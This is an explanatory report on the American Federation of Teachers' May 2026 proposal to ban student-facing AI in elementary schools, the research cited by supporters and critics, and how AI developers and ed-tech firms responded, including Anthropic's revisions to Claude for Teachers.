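# Reactions to the American Federation of Teachers' May 2026 call to ban AI in elementary classrooms

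## What the AFT demanded on 27 May 2026, and what led up to it

On 27 May 2026 Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), called on elementary schools in the United States to stop giving pupils artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Speaking at the National Press Club in Washington, she presented the demand as part of a ten-point plan that also covered classroom screens, companion chatbots, privacy, research, school funding and a tax on technology companies. Over the next six months AI developers, sellers of ed tech (education technology, the devices and software that schools use), parents' groups, other unions, school districts and lawmakers all took positions on the same issues. Some had started before she spoke, so what they did afterwards was not necessarily a response to her speech.

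The AFT is the country's second-largest teachers' union, after the National Education Association (NEA), which has about 3 million members. *Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On*, the AFT's 27 May press release, gives its membership as 1.8 million, including nurses, university staff and government employees as well as schoolteachers. Its largest affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), represents nearly 200,000 people in New York City. Weingarten, who once taught civics at a Brooklyn high school, has led the AFT since 2008.

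Her demand concerned "student-facing" AI, which pupils use themselves, such as a chatbot or an automated tutor. A chatbot that a teacher uses to draft a worksheet is not student-facing. Most of the products in dispute run on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt.

### Who decides what American schools use

Weingarten could ask for a ban, but the AFT had no power to impose one. Weingarten (2026) said in her speech, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, that public education has always been "a state and local responsibility". About 13,000 school districts run the schools, and the district usually buys software, hands out laptops and decides whether pupils may use a chatbot. A district can also reverse its policy quickly. New York City's school system first banned AI from its classrooms, and a few months later its then chancellor, David Banks,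 promised to help schools adopt it.

State legislatures can bind every district in a state, and many have done so with phones. Weingarten counted 31 states with bans during the school day, while Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, cited the trade newspaper Education Week's count of at least 38 states with a ban or a looser restriction. The federal government pays for programmes for poor and disabled pupils, enforces civil rights law and funds research. It also sets minimum privacy standards for pupils' education records through the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It does not choose classroom software, but under President Trump it has encouraged schools to adopt AI. By October 2025, more than 100 companies and other organisations had signed up to help pay for AI education.

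A union can negotiate rules on AI through its labour contracts. Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026, and the AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had already put language on AI into its new agreement. How much a union can achieve this way depends on the state. Whiteboard Advisors (2026), an education consultancy, noted in its newsletter on the day of the speech that the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a think tank, had just ranked teachers' unions by strength, with Vermont and California at the top and Mississippi and North Carolina among the weakest.

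### The Academy, July 2025

Less than eleven months before the speech, the union had partnered with three AI companies. Weingarten began talks with Microsoft in 2023 and later approached OpenAI. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she told the Associated Press (Gecker, 2025, *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*). According to OpenAI, she signed an agreement with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, on 10 June 2025. On 8 July the partners announced the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a training centre for teachers at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan.

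The three companies' contributions totaled $23 million over five years. According to Gecker, Microsoft's share was $12.5 million, OpenAI's was $10 million ($8 million in funding and $2 million in technical resources), and Anthropic's was $500,000. In return, the AFT set out to train 400,000 educators, roughly a tenth of the country's teachers. Educators, not the companies, were to design and lead the courses. The union would own the material, and trainers could use any company's tools. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum.

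At one workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, about 50 teachers spent three hours making lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and school tools including Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot. One first-grade teacher planned to have AI illustrate vocabulary flashcards in English and Spanish. By March 2026, according to Education Week (2026), the Academy was using teachers to train other teachers in New York City, with limited support from the developers.

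Critics went for the companies' motives. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that teachers who explain how they would use a product are giving its maker valuable information. "Who's training who?" she asked in Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). Trevor Griffey, who teaches labour studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that companies could use such deals to market AI to students. These are fair worries about influence. But the Academy trains adults, and a union can consistently pay for that while opposing chatbots for seven-year-olds. (The NEA had a much smaller deal of its own, a $325,000 Microsoft grant for online training.)

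Weingarten was still arguing for training two months before the speech. At an event recorded in OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026), she said that "educators have to know it, regardless of what you think about it" and reported 1,200 sign-ups for a single webinar. She described "a lot of distrust" among teachers and blamed the Trump administration for offering no guardrails on safety, privacy or misinformation.

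### Parents' campaigns before the speech

Parents had been objecting to school laptops well before the AFT took up the issue. In December 2025 a federal official, Arielle Roth, held a listening session on children's screen time. Roth (2025) said there that most parents worry about school-issued devices as well as phones. By February 2026 NBC News was reporting on families who had opted their children out of school laptops and gone back to pen and paper.

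The campaign against AI in New York City's schools began at about the same time. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, a petition by Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, asked for a temporary ban in the city's public schools. It first addressed Zohran Mamdani as mayor-elect, so it dates from before he took office in January 2026. The moratorium would stop the city from signing new contracts for AI products and suspend products already in use that are student-facing or mine student data, including AI built into a curriculum. The city would use the two years to work out how to assess the risks. The listed signers include three members of MORE, a caucus inside the UFT, one of them a third-grade teacher, so some of the AFT's own members were asking for more than Weingarten later did.

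On 16 April 2026, supporters of the petition rallied at New York's City Hall. The same day, Fairplay, a children's advocacy group in Boston, published a call for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI from prekindergarten through twelfth grade. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada signed the call.

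Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) relies heavily on the idea of cognitive offloading, which means handing to a tool the thinking that a pupil would otherwise do. Emily Cherkin, a screen-time consultant who helped write the statement, argued in Gioino (2026), *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young*, that adults who offload a skill at least had it once, whereas children who never build skills "have none to offload". The coalition also complained that some schools had introduced generative AI products without telling parents, and that Anthropic barred users under 18 while MagicSchool, a widely used classroom platform, ran on Anthropic's models.

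Applied literally, Fairplay's five conditions for ending what it called a pause would make it permanent. A product would have to improve learning without causing cognitive offloading, "demonstrate absolute safety for students", put privacy and climate first, never stand in for a teacher, and not be used for cheating. It is hard to think of any software or textbook that could show absolute safety, and pupils can cheat with almost anything.

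By the end of April there were two proposals, both covering every grade and both nominally temporary. The AFT's later proposal covered fewer grades and had no end date.

Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist whose work on test scores Weingarten cited in her 27 May speech, also signed Fairplay's statement. This shows that she was reading some of the same people as the campaigners, but not that they influenced her. Her tone had been hardening that spring. In April, the AFT reported, she joined Senator Bernie Sanders to warn about unregulated AI, and in a Fortune commentary on 6 May Weingarten (2026) called human teachers "irreplaceable".

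### The Newark visit

On 26 May, Newark Public Schools, New Jersey's largest school district, announced that Weingarten had toured Park Elementary School to see how it uses AI. Pupils there work with Khanmigo, an AI tutor made by the nonprofit Khan Academy. The district quoted her as saying she was glad to have spent time learning how staff "integrate AI in the classroom", and as calling it "a very instructive visit". In her speech at the Press Club the next day, she said that students need "real human beings, not robots and not chatbots".

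Her later account was much less enthusiastic. "The classroom is very quiet, and it's basically a super duper tutoring center," she said in June, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten said Newark Public Schools visit confirmed her fears about AI* (2026). She said pupils told her that Khanmigo reinforced what they knew but did not teach them anything new, and that they became excited only once, when a teacher took a few of them aside for a science experiment. In the district's release, pupils said nearly the opposite, and one said the chatbot helped them "learn new things". Both accounts come from interested parties, and a guided tour is weak evidence for either.

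The Newark district said that maths scores rose among pupils in its pilot, but it has not released the data. It still expanded Khanmigo to 13 more schools, and to grades 3 to 8, in 2024–25. In April 2026 Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, gave Newark an award for its use of Khanmigo. That same month, he said he was disappointed with how the chatbot had performed in schools.

Weingarten said that during the visit she told the superintendent, Roger León, what she was about to say in public, so the plan did not come out of the visit.

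### The ten points

The union published the plan as a one-page text, the AFT's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*. In order, the points are:

1. "No screens (including online assessments)" for pupils from prekindergarten through second grade, "unless there is a compelling reason".
2. "No student-facing AI in elementary schools". Educators must supervise all other student-facing AI, and there should be a "total ban" on companion chatbots "until at least age 16".
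3. Active learning, such as projects and career-connected courses, as "the norm across all grade levels". This includes redesigning "accountability", the system under which states judge schools largely by standardised tests.
4. "A solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civic engagement".
5. A "focus on well-being". In the speech this meant community schools, which bring health and social services into the building. Weingarten noted that she had proposed the same thing in her first speech as president.
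6. Protection for "intellectual property and academic freedom", and support for educators to make "classroom-based decisions about technology integration".
7. "A new gold standard for safety and privacy". Providers that cannot meet it "should not be eligible to serve K-12 education", that is, kindergarten through twelfth grade. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to its main tenets "in principle", Weingarten said.
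8. An independent research consortium, which "should not be paid for by the industries whose products are being researched". The union did not hold its own teacher training to that rule.
9. "Adequate funding of education by states and the federal government", and no further loss of public money to vouchers, which help families pay for private schools.
10. "A 'tech tax' on Big Tech's earnings and on some business operations", to pay for harms such as lost jobs. The AFT named no rate. Its spokesman, Andrew Crook, said in Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* that the union had not asked its partner companies about the tax.

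Only points 1 and 2 limit what pupils may use. Neither specifies a date or a body to enact it, although in its press release the union demanded an "immediate end" to student-facing AI in elementary schools. The AFT was asking for much of the rest of the plan before ChatGPT was released, and Sparks described the larger plan as close to traditional progressive proposals for schools.

### Three rules with three different cut-offs

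News reports have tended to conflate the restrictions. Chalkbeat, for example, reported in July that Weingarten was calling for "a ban on AI chatbots through age 16", but the AFT's rule covers only one kind of chatbot. Its plan would still allow a fifteen-year-old to ask ChatGPT about the causes of the First World War with a teacher supervising.

The screen rule applies through second grade and covers devices, including tablets without AI, as well as online tests. It allows exceptions for compelling reasons, and the AFT gives the example of supporting a pupil with special needs.

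The elementary AI rule covers software that pupils use and applies in every elementary grade, with no written exceptions. The AFT said its purpose was to prevent harm and build "skills like relationship-building and persistence".

The companion rule covers chatbots that simulate a human relationship. It applies by age instead of grade, and its wording does not limit it to schools. The AFT could not get it from a school district alone, since teenagers use companion chatbots mostly at home.

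Teachers may still use AI under all three rules. Older students may too, but only if an educator supervises them, even in lessons about AI.

A company might offer a school an AI reading tutor, a tablet program that listens to a child read aloud, corrects mistakes and chooses the next passage.

| Pupil | Screen rule | Elementary AI rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-grader, aged 7 or 8 | Applies | Applies | No tutor, and ordinarily no tablet |
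| Fourth-grader, aged 9 or 10 | Does not apply | Applies | No tutor, but reading software without AI is allowed |
| Eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14 | Does not apply | Does not apply in a middle school | Tutor allowed if an educator supervises |

The companion rule would affect the three children only if the company made the tutor act like a friend. The rule would then bar the product for the eighth-grader as well. The company would also have to meet the privacy standard in point 7 before it could sell to the school.

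The exception to the screen rule would let a second-grader with a disability use a tablet. Read literally, though, the elementary AI rule would still keep an AI tutor off that tablet, along with any AI program that reads text aloud to a child who cannot see the page. The union probably did not intend that, since its own earlier guidelines recommended text-to-speech tools for visually impaired pupils. But a district that copied the wording would have to add its own exception to allow these tools.

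The eighth-grader's case is less clear than the table suggests, because the AFT did not define "elementary". In many districts elementary school ends at fifth grade, but Park Elementary in Newark runs from prekindergarten through eighth. The pupils in the district's release were discussing scientific notation and the Pythagorean theorem, which are usually eighth-grade topics. Whether they would lose Khanmigo depends on whether "elementary" refers to the school's name or the pupil's age. "Supervised" is also vague, since it could mean that a teacher is in the room or that a teacher reviews the transcripts later.

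As for the first-grade teacher in San Antonio, her AI-illustrated flashcards would be fine. She would have to print them.

### Did the union reverse itself?

"I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire," Weingarten said in the speech. The AFT's press release worded this as "not calling for a total ban on AI". Both versions are accurate for the school system as a whole, since teachers and older pupils would keep their tools. But the proposed ban on elementary pupils using AI in class is total, with no written exceptions.

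Reporters immediately noticed the contrast with 2025. Sparks opened her report by saying that the AFT had wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies the previous summer, but now wanted to keep much student use of AI out of classrooms. Whiteboard Advisors compared the speech with Weingarten's August 2025 remark to TIME about a technology as transformational as the printing press: "shame on you if you hide from it".

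Weingarten kept her position on teacher training, defending the Academy in the speech and repeating that educators must understand AI. Her position on privacy also changed little. When asked in July 2025 what teachers most urgently needed to understand about AI, she answered "privacy" and said that schools needed "digital agreements with the companies" (Sparks, 2025, *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kids' Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*). Point 7 repeats that idea and adds a penalty.

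Her opposition to screens had grown. In the same interview, she already wanted to "start revisiting all the reliance that we do on screens", one step at a time, but she put the blame mainly on phones and addictive algorithms and treated classroom computers as something different. Ten months later, she wanted those computers removed from every classroom below third grade.

The main change is in the AFT's position on young pupils' own use of AI. The best record of its earlier position is *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025), which the union updated that March. There the AFT left educators to decide "when, whether and how" to bring technology into a lesson. It asked that tools suit a pupil's age and ability, but set no minimum grade. It even praised "adaptive learning platforms" that adjust the difficulty of a task as the pupil works, as the reading tutor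 in the example above does. In her keynote that July, *A Moment Like Never Before*, Weingarten (2025) saw "real promise" in AI to "personalize instruction and engage students", while denying any "blind trust". According to Chalkbeat, the union had also promoted Khanmigo.

In the AFT's defence, the classroom examples in its 2025 guidelines lean towards older pupils, such as eleventh- and twelfth-graders in Rhode Island who used ChatGPT to plan an events business. The guidelines also state that technology must never replace contact between teachers and children, and they suggest days without screens. Before it called for a ban, the union had left the decision to teachers and had not campaigned for chatbots in second grade.

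That is in tension with point 6 of the new plan, which says educators should still make classroom decisions about technology. The AFT seems to have noticed this, because its press release, unlike the one-page plan, adds that teachers would make those decisions "within the bounds of informed state and local policies and guardrails".

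## The research that supporters and critics cited

Weingarten took much of her evidence from Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who runs an education consulting company. Chalkbeat reported that she cited him in calling for both the screen ban and the AI ban. Horvath focuses mainly on classroom screens in general, however.

In the speech, which the AFT published in full, she described Horvath's analysis of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test. She said fourth- and eighth-graders' reading and maths scores had risen for years and began to decline after states expanded ed tech. She granted that "correlation is not causation" but added that Horvath cites research finding the same pattern across countries, subjects and years. Smartphones and the pandemic reached all those places too, so the wider pattern is weaker evidence that ed tech caused the decline than it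 seems.

### Horvath's case against screens

Horvath set out his argument in a self-published book, *The Digital Delusion* (2026), and gave a US Senate committee a short version in January 2026. In *Written Testimony*, he relied first on international tests. In PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, pupils who reported more computer use at school scored lower in reading, maths and science. He reported similar patterns in two tests of younger pupils. He also said that pupils on classroom devices spend up to 38 minutes of every hour off task, but the paper he cited for this is about laptops in "large lecture classes", not elementary classrooms.

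In Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* (2026), Matt Barnum found no "smoking-gun data" that ed tech had caused the fall in scores. Horvath accepted that his evidence was correlational and asked readers to weigh all of it together. Schools often put struggling pupils on remedial software, so heavy users could score lower even if the software did them no harm.

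Horvath's other main argument comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and express the result as an effect size, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.21 would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Horvath combined 398 meta-analyses covering 21,155 studies. The overall effect was +0.29 in favour of technology, according to *A Latter-Day Luddite Pulls the Plug on EdTech*, Education Next's review of his book. He then subtracted 0.42, his figure for the average effect of ordinary classroom teaching, and reported the result, −0.13, to the Senate.

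The subtraction, which turns a benefit into a harm, is hard to defend. If a study compares a class using software with a class taught normally, the comparison already accounts for ordinary teaching, so subtracting it again counts it twice. Horvath is right that many education studies have poor comparison groups, but deducting 0.42 from all of them does not fix that. Elizabeth Tipton, a Northwestern University statistician who is herself sceptical of ed tech, told Chalkbeat that his benchmark was wildly unrealistic and that any effect above zero in a careful study would be encouraging. She also doubted that anyone should rely on so many old and often weak studies, which is a reason to distrust the +0.29 as well.

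His case for reading on paper is stronger. He reported that across 377 studies, readers understood less on screens than on paper, with an effect size of −0.16. Barnum thought this was perhaps the strongest part of the case, though researchers still debate it. The finding gives some support to the AFT's rule against screens through second grade.

It gives none to the rule against AI, and one of Horvath's own figures counts against it. "Intelligent tutoring systems", programs that adapt practice and give feedback, averaged +0.10 even after he subtracted 0.42. *Not Just Screen Time* (Boden, 2026), a white paper for the company behind the AI reading tutor Amira, argued that Amira meets every criterion for Horvath's exception. But an average for a whole category cannot show that any one product works, and most of that research predates chatbots.

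### Two studies of university students

Reporters covering the dispute often paired one favourable study of AI with one unfavourable one. For example, Walker (2026) wrote in the Axios report *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that AI tutors can improve learning, but that other research had linked AI-assisted essay writing to "weaker critical thinking". Neither of the two studies behind these claims tested children.

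The favourable result comes from a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024) puts the number of students at 194. Gregory Kestin, who taught the course, and his colleagues randomly assigned students to learn one topic in class or from an AI tutor in their dormitories, then swapped the groups the next week. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by short tests before and after each lesson.

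The study compared the AI tutor with classes in which Kestin's students worked through problems with their peers and got feedback from him. Press accounts have described these classes as lectures, which makes the result sound less impressive than it is. But the study covered only two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow. The researchers gave the tutor correct solutions, told it to reveal one step at a time, and supervised the sessions over Zoom. Kestin did not see the result as an argument for replacing human teaching.

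The essay study came from Nataliya Kosmyna's team at the MIT Media Lab. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 to write 20-minute essays while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google and a third used neither. Fifty-four students completed three essays each. The ChatGPT group had the least connectivity between brain regions and was worst at quoting its own essays. Eighteen of the students returned to write a fourth essay under changed conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed more connectivity than before, but less than students who had worked unaided from the start.

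None of this tests critical thinking. Low connectivity is also ambiguous because, as Kosmyna pointed out, high connectivity can be a sign of inefficient or overloaded thinking. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They complained that the statistics were unclear and that results were reported in opposite directions in different places. They also noted that the Google group quoted its essays as well as the unaided group did, which does not fit the idea that thinking steadily weakens as people hand more of a task to a tool. Kosmyna and Hauptmann, two of the researchers, asked journalists in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025) not to use words such as "harm" or "dumb".

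A trial with high-school students is better evidence of cognitive offloading than the research campaigners cited. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), these students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm, so the tool's design mattered, at least for teenagers.

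### Trials with elementary pupils

For children aged about 5 to 11, there is a modest amount of research on AI reading tutors, much of it from the companies that sell them, and very little on chatbots.

The reading programme Amira listens to a child read aloud and corrects mistakes. Its entry on Evidence for ESSA, a site that rates school programmes, lists one randomised trial, which tested an earlier version. The trial involved 178 struggling readers in grades 1 to 4 at two suburban schools. Those who used the programme for 20 to 25 minutes a day over seven months outperformed those who read silently, with a large effect size of 0.64. Silent reading is a weak comparison because nobody corrects the child.

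The larger studies of Amira are not randomised. In Texas, Amira's own research team matched users with similar non-users among 15,424 kindergartners and first-graders in 2024–25. Users came out ahead by 0.26 in kindergarten and 0.06 in first grade. For Louisiana, Shah, Scanlan and Wall (2025), in *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public schools*, did a similar analysis under contract to Amira, with 79,084 pupils. The federal government's research reviewers published the average scores in What Works Clearinghouse's *Amira Learning® in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026):

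| Grade | Amira users | Matched non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 433.04 | 433.77 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 457.89 | 455.14 | +2.75 |
| 2 | 441.62 | 439.97 | +1.65 |
| 3 | 445.80 | 444.60 | +1.20 |
| 4 | 740.24 | 741.90 | −1.66 |
| 5 | 741.04 | 741.49 | −0.45 |

(Grades 4 and 5 took a different test.) The differences are all statistically significant, but with this many pupils even small differences can be, and half of them favour the children without Amira. Boden nevertheless reported positive associations "at every grade level" from the same study. She was referring to the amount of use, as pupils who used Amira heavily did better than matched non-users. But heavy users may also be keener or have more attentive teachers. Only 5% to 19% of pupils, depending on the grade, reached the recommended 20 minutes a week.

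Low use of AI tutors is common. A Utah evaluation found that at-risk readers who used Amira outperformed similar pupils who did not, but only 249 of 8,036 pupils used it for the recommended time, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026).

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) reported two randomised trials of an unnamed AI reading tutor with 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5. All the children had access to the tutor and were supposed to use it for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some were assigned to work alone, and the others had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. Nearly half of the children assigned to work alone never used the tutor, and that group averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Helpers raised use by one to four minutes a week, but reading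 scores did not improve. The children who used the tutor tended to be the stronger readers.

Critics of AI in schools could easily misuse this result. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials tested the helpers and could not show whether the tutor worked. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

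Education Week has reported on two other studies. A 2025 randomised trial found that Dysolve, a program for pupils with reading disabilities, raised reading scores among elementary and middle-school pupils. In the other, children who read with a parent had better listening comprehension than those who read with an AI.

The results of the study most relevant to the dispute are not out yet. Boston University's *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* randomly assigns first- to third-graders to ten weeks of tutoring by Amira, an AI tutor, tutoring by a human, or their usual activities. Amira is a partner in the research, but the university funds it.

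The main trial of Khanmigo, the chatbot Weingarten saw in Newark, covers older pupils. Oreopoulos and Low followed grades 6 to 8, roughly ages 11 to 14, in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils in remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy exercises and could open Khanmigo with one click, while other grades had their usual remedial lessons. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the researchers would expect from the exercises without the chatbot. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. There seems to be no published trial of Khanmigo in elementary grades, although Newark has been using it from third grade.

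Susanna Loeb, who worked on the Robinson trials and directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, told Jacobson there is no "solid research showing that AI tutoring can work in the U.S. at scale". Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, answered that no comparable product had gone through as many independent tests with such consistently positive results, but the Louisiana averages are not consistently positive.

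### How many classrooms use AI

About 45% of elementary educators say they use AI in the classroom at least weekly, compared with roughly three-quarters in middle and high schools, according to an IBM and Morning Consult survey cited in Tech Brew's *No bots before high school*. An educator who makes worksheets with AI could answer yes, so the figure does not measure how many pupils use it. The same article cites a Common Sense Media survey in which almost a quarter of children aged 9 to 17 used AI every day. That age range excludes most elementary pupils, and the figure does not separate use at school from use at home.

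In Route Fifty's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9 million proposal* (2024), a consultant for the company selling an Amira-based tutor said that 46,000 pupils in 162 New York City public schools had used it. They may not have used it much, since pupils elsewhere spent little time on such programs.

### What carries over to young children

In *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)*, Adam Sparks, a newsletter writer and not the Education Week reporter, makes the useful objection to Horvath that a laptop is a medium, not a teaching method. A child can watch cartoons on a tablet or read aloud to it, and an average over both uses is a poor guide to either. The same is true of AI, and Education Week has noted that "AI tutoring" could refer to a wide range of things. ChatGPT can write a student's essay, which is the worry about offloading, but a child using Amira still has to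 read the words.

The essay writers in Boston already knew how to write, so we cannot tell from their results what happens to a child who has not learned yet. The effect could well be worse. The good results from Harvard do not carry over to young children either, because the Harvard students could read fluently, type a question and recognise when they were confused. Middle-schoolers in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo anything of substance, and second-graders seem unlikely to do better.

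### Two rules for deciding under weak evidence

Horvath wants sellers to prove that a product helps before schools use it, and asked Congress to require independent, replicated trials before large-scale use of federally funded products. Boden also wants "proven technology", but she thinks Amira already meets that standard.

States and districts are buying AI tutors "faster than the evidence can tell them what works", according to *Research on AI Tutoring*, a summary from Loeb's centre, the National Student Support Accelerator. Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, said that ed tech "should be pulled out" if it was not producing better outcomes. Her test would let schools adopt a product without proof that it works, but they would not wait for it to cause harm before removing it.

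If schools require proof of benefit before allowing a product, Khanmigo stays out of elementary classrooms. Amira's case is arguable, because the evidence is one good but small trial of an earlier version and mixed results since. If schools instead require proof of harm before banning a product, both are allowed, because nobody has shown that either one harms young children.

Struggling readers could miss some useful practice if schools demand proof of benefit before using AI, especially in a school that cannot afford human tutors. But if schools wait for proof of harm before acting, children could lose part of the years in which they learn to read, and the damage might not appear in test scores until later. For the youngest pupils, it seems fairer to put the burden of proof on the sellers, who have the money and access to run trials. The standard must still be one that a product could meet,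 unlike Fairplay's "absolute safety".

The AFT's elementary rule does not really follow either approach. The union proposed a research consortium to study AI but did not specify what result would allow AI tutors back into classrooms. A ban in schools would not stop the Boston trial, which takes place over video calls with children whose parents have signed them up.

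## How AI developers and ed-tech companies replied, May to August 2026

Weingarten gave the first account of what AI developers thought of the plan. On the day of the speech, Chalkbeat quoted her as saying that Microsoft and OpenAI, which help pay for the AFT's training academy, had agreed "in principle to our overarching tenets and standards". But the union had not asked the companies about the tax, and it is unclear whether it had asked them about the elementary ban.

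The union wanted the companies to sign a contract on privacy and safety that its Academy was negotiating, which became the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools (the Standard). Weingarten described it as "a binding agreement between America's K-12 schools and any provider" of AI services, according to K-12 Dive. She also told Sparks that the companies had been slow to sign up fully because they would have to change their products. The AFT announced Microsoft's signature only in September, when an Anthropic spokesperson was still telling Fortune (2026) that the company had been "working with AFT on shaping a gold standard". In May, "in principle" therefore meant that the companies liked the aims but had not accepted the terms.

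Public replies to the elementary ban itself from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, MagicSchool or the textbook publisher HMH are hard to find, and there may be none. This doesn't necessarily mean the companies agree with the ban. Microsoft and Google both offer versions of their chatbots for schools, and a company negotiating with a union has good reason to avoid a dispute with the union's president.

The industry said even less about the tax. The AFT had named no rate, and Sparks could not establish whether the tax would fall only on companies that develop AI, so companies had little basis for estimating what they would owe. The comments came from outside the industry. In *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (2026), Georgetown University researchers Jones and Beam connected the idea with other Democratic proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a tax code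 that rewards employing people, and Representative Greg Casar had suggested a "token tax" to pay for retraining and for routes into jobs that lack workers. (Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process.) Jones and Beam thought schools would "presumably" get some of the money.

### Claude for Teachers

On 14 July Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for staff in American schools. It complied with the AFT's elementary rule because Anthropic already barred users under 18. In the launch post, Anthropic called the effects of AI tools for students "mixed" and argued that tools for teachers could improve both teaching and results. This was the closest the company came to giving a view on the union's demand, and it was similar to the union's own view. Anthropic's models still reached pupils through other companies' products, as Fairplay had complained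 in April.

Anthropic also said it was working with the AFT to align its terms and privacy practices with the union's standards. Weingarten said in the post that it was "important that Anthropic is committing to these principles".

Anthropic's announcement of Claude for Teachers drew criticism for its examples. As first published, it suggested that teachers upload class rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records, and have Claude go through each day's exit tickets, the short answers that pupils hand in at the end of a lesson. In Langreo (2026), *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, the privacy specialist Amelia Vance pointed out that FERPA governs school districts, not companies, so a company cannot declare itself compliant. She added that teachers can very rarely consent on their own to sharing pupils' data. Mark Racine, a former technology leader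 in Boston's public schools, liked the extra competition but objected that Anthropic had bypassed the district officials who vet such tools. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, replied that teachers should always follow district policy and that a version for districts was coming.

Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, also criticized Weingarten. In Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, he noted that a quiz in the free training course treated individual teachers as responsible for complying with FERPA, and he asked whether this was the "Gold Standard" she had in mind. By 27 July he had heard of a district that was banning the tool. Three school lawyers in Connecticut raised the same problem more calmly. In Maher, Smith and Zittoun (2026), *Anthropic Launches Free “Claude for Teachers” AI Tool*, they warned districts that the examples involved identifiable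 pupil information, although no district was buying or managing the tool.

Anthropic amended its post twice that summer. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data. On 28 August it changed its examples to describe the diagnostics and exit tickets as "de-identified", and explained that using identifiable information requires authorisation from the school or district. The same day it released a version that a district can manage itself under a single privacy agreement for all its staff, described in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). On its help page, *Claude for Teachers*, Anthropic tells teachers to leave out identifiable information if they have an individual account and no authorisation.

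This is the right correction, but for teachers with individual accounts it mostly changed the instructions. One of the revised examples has Claude review exit tickets at 4pm every school day while the teacher drives home, but someone has to remove the students' names first.

Weingarten's endorsement looks premature. In May she wanted schools to turn away any company that would not sign her contract, and in July she endorsed a product whose maker had not signed it. In her defence, negotiations were continuing and the product was for adults, though adults can offload their thinking too. Dylan Kane, a maths teacher in Colorado who had tried several chatbots, told Langreo that they help skilled teachers a little and "risk de-skilling newer teachers". The AFT's ten points address this risk only by asking for support so that educators can use technology well. Anthropic did plan to evaluate the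 product in Detroit's schools, looking at teachers' wellbeing and practice.

### The companies with pupils to lose

The elementary ban would do Anthropic little direct harm. It would hurt Khan Academy and Amira considerably more, since both have products in those grades. They argued against bans in much more detail, though it isn't clear that either was responding to the AFT.

Sal Khan defended Khanmigo in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, which is undated and does not name the union, so he may have written it before the speech. Some people had taken his remarks in April to mean that AI tutoring had failed. In the piece, he conceded that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped, and said that Khan Academy had since rebuilt it. The first version helped only when pupils noticed they were stuck and asked for help. The new one prompts them to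 explain how they reached an answer, which Khan calls "cognitive onloading".

The redesign targets the weakness in the Tennessee trial, where pupils rarely asked the chatbot anything of substance. Khan offered no trial of the new version. He pointed to gains on state maths tests in Newark but credited them to pupils "using Khan Academy", which includes the ordinary exercises that could explain the gains in Tennessee.

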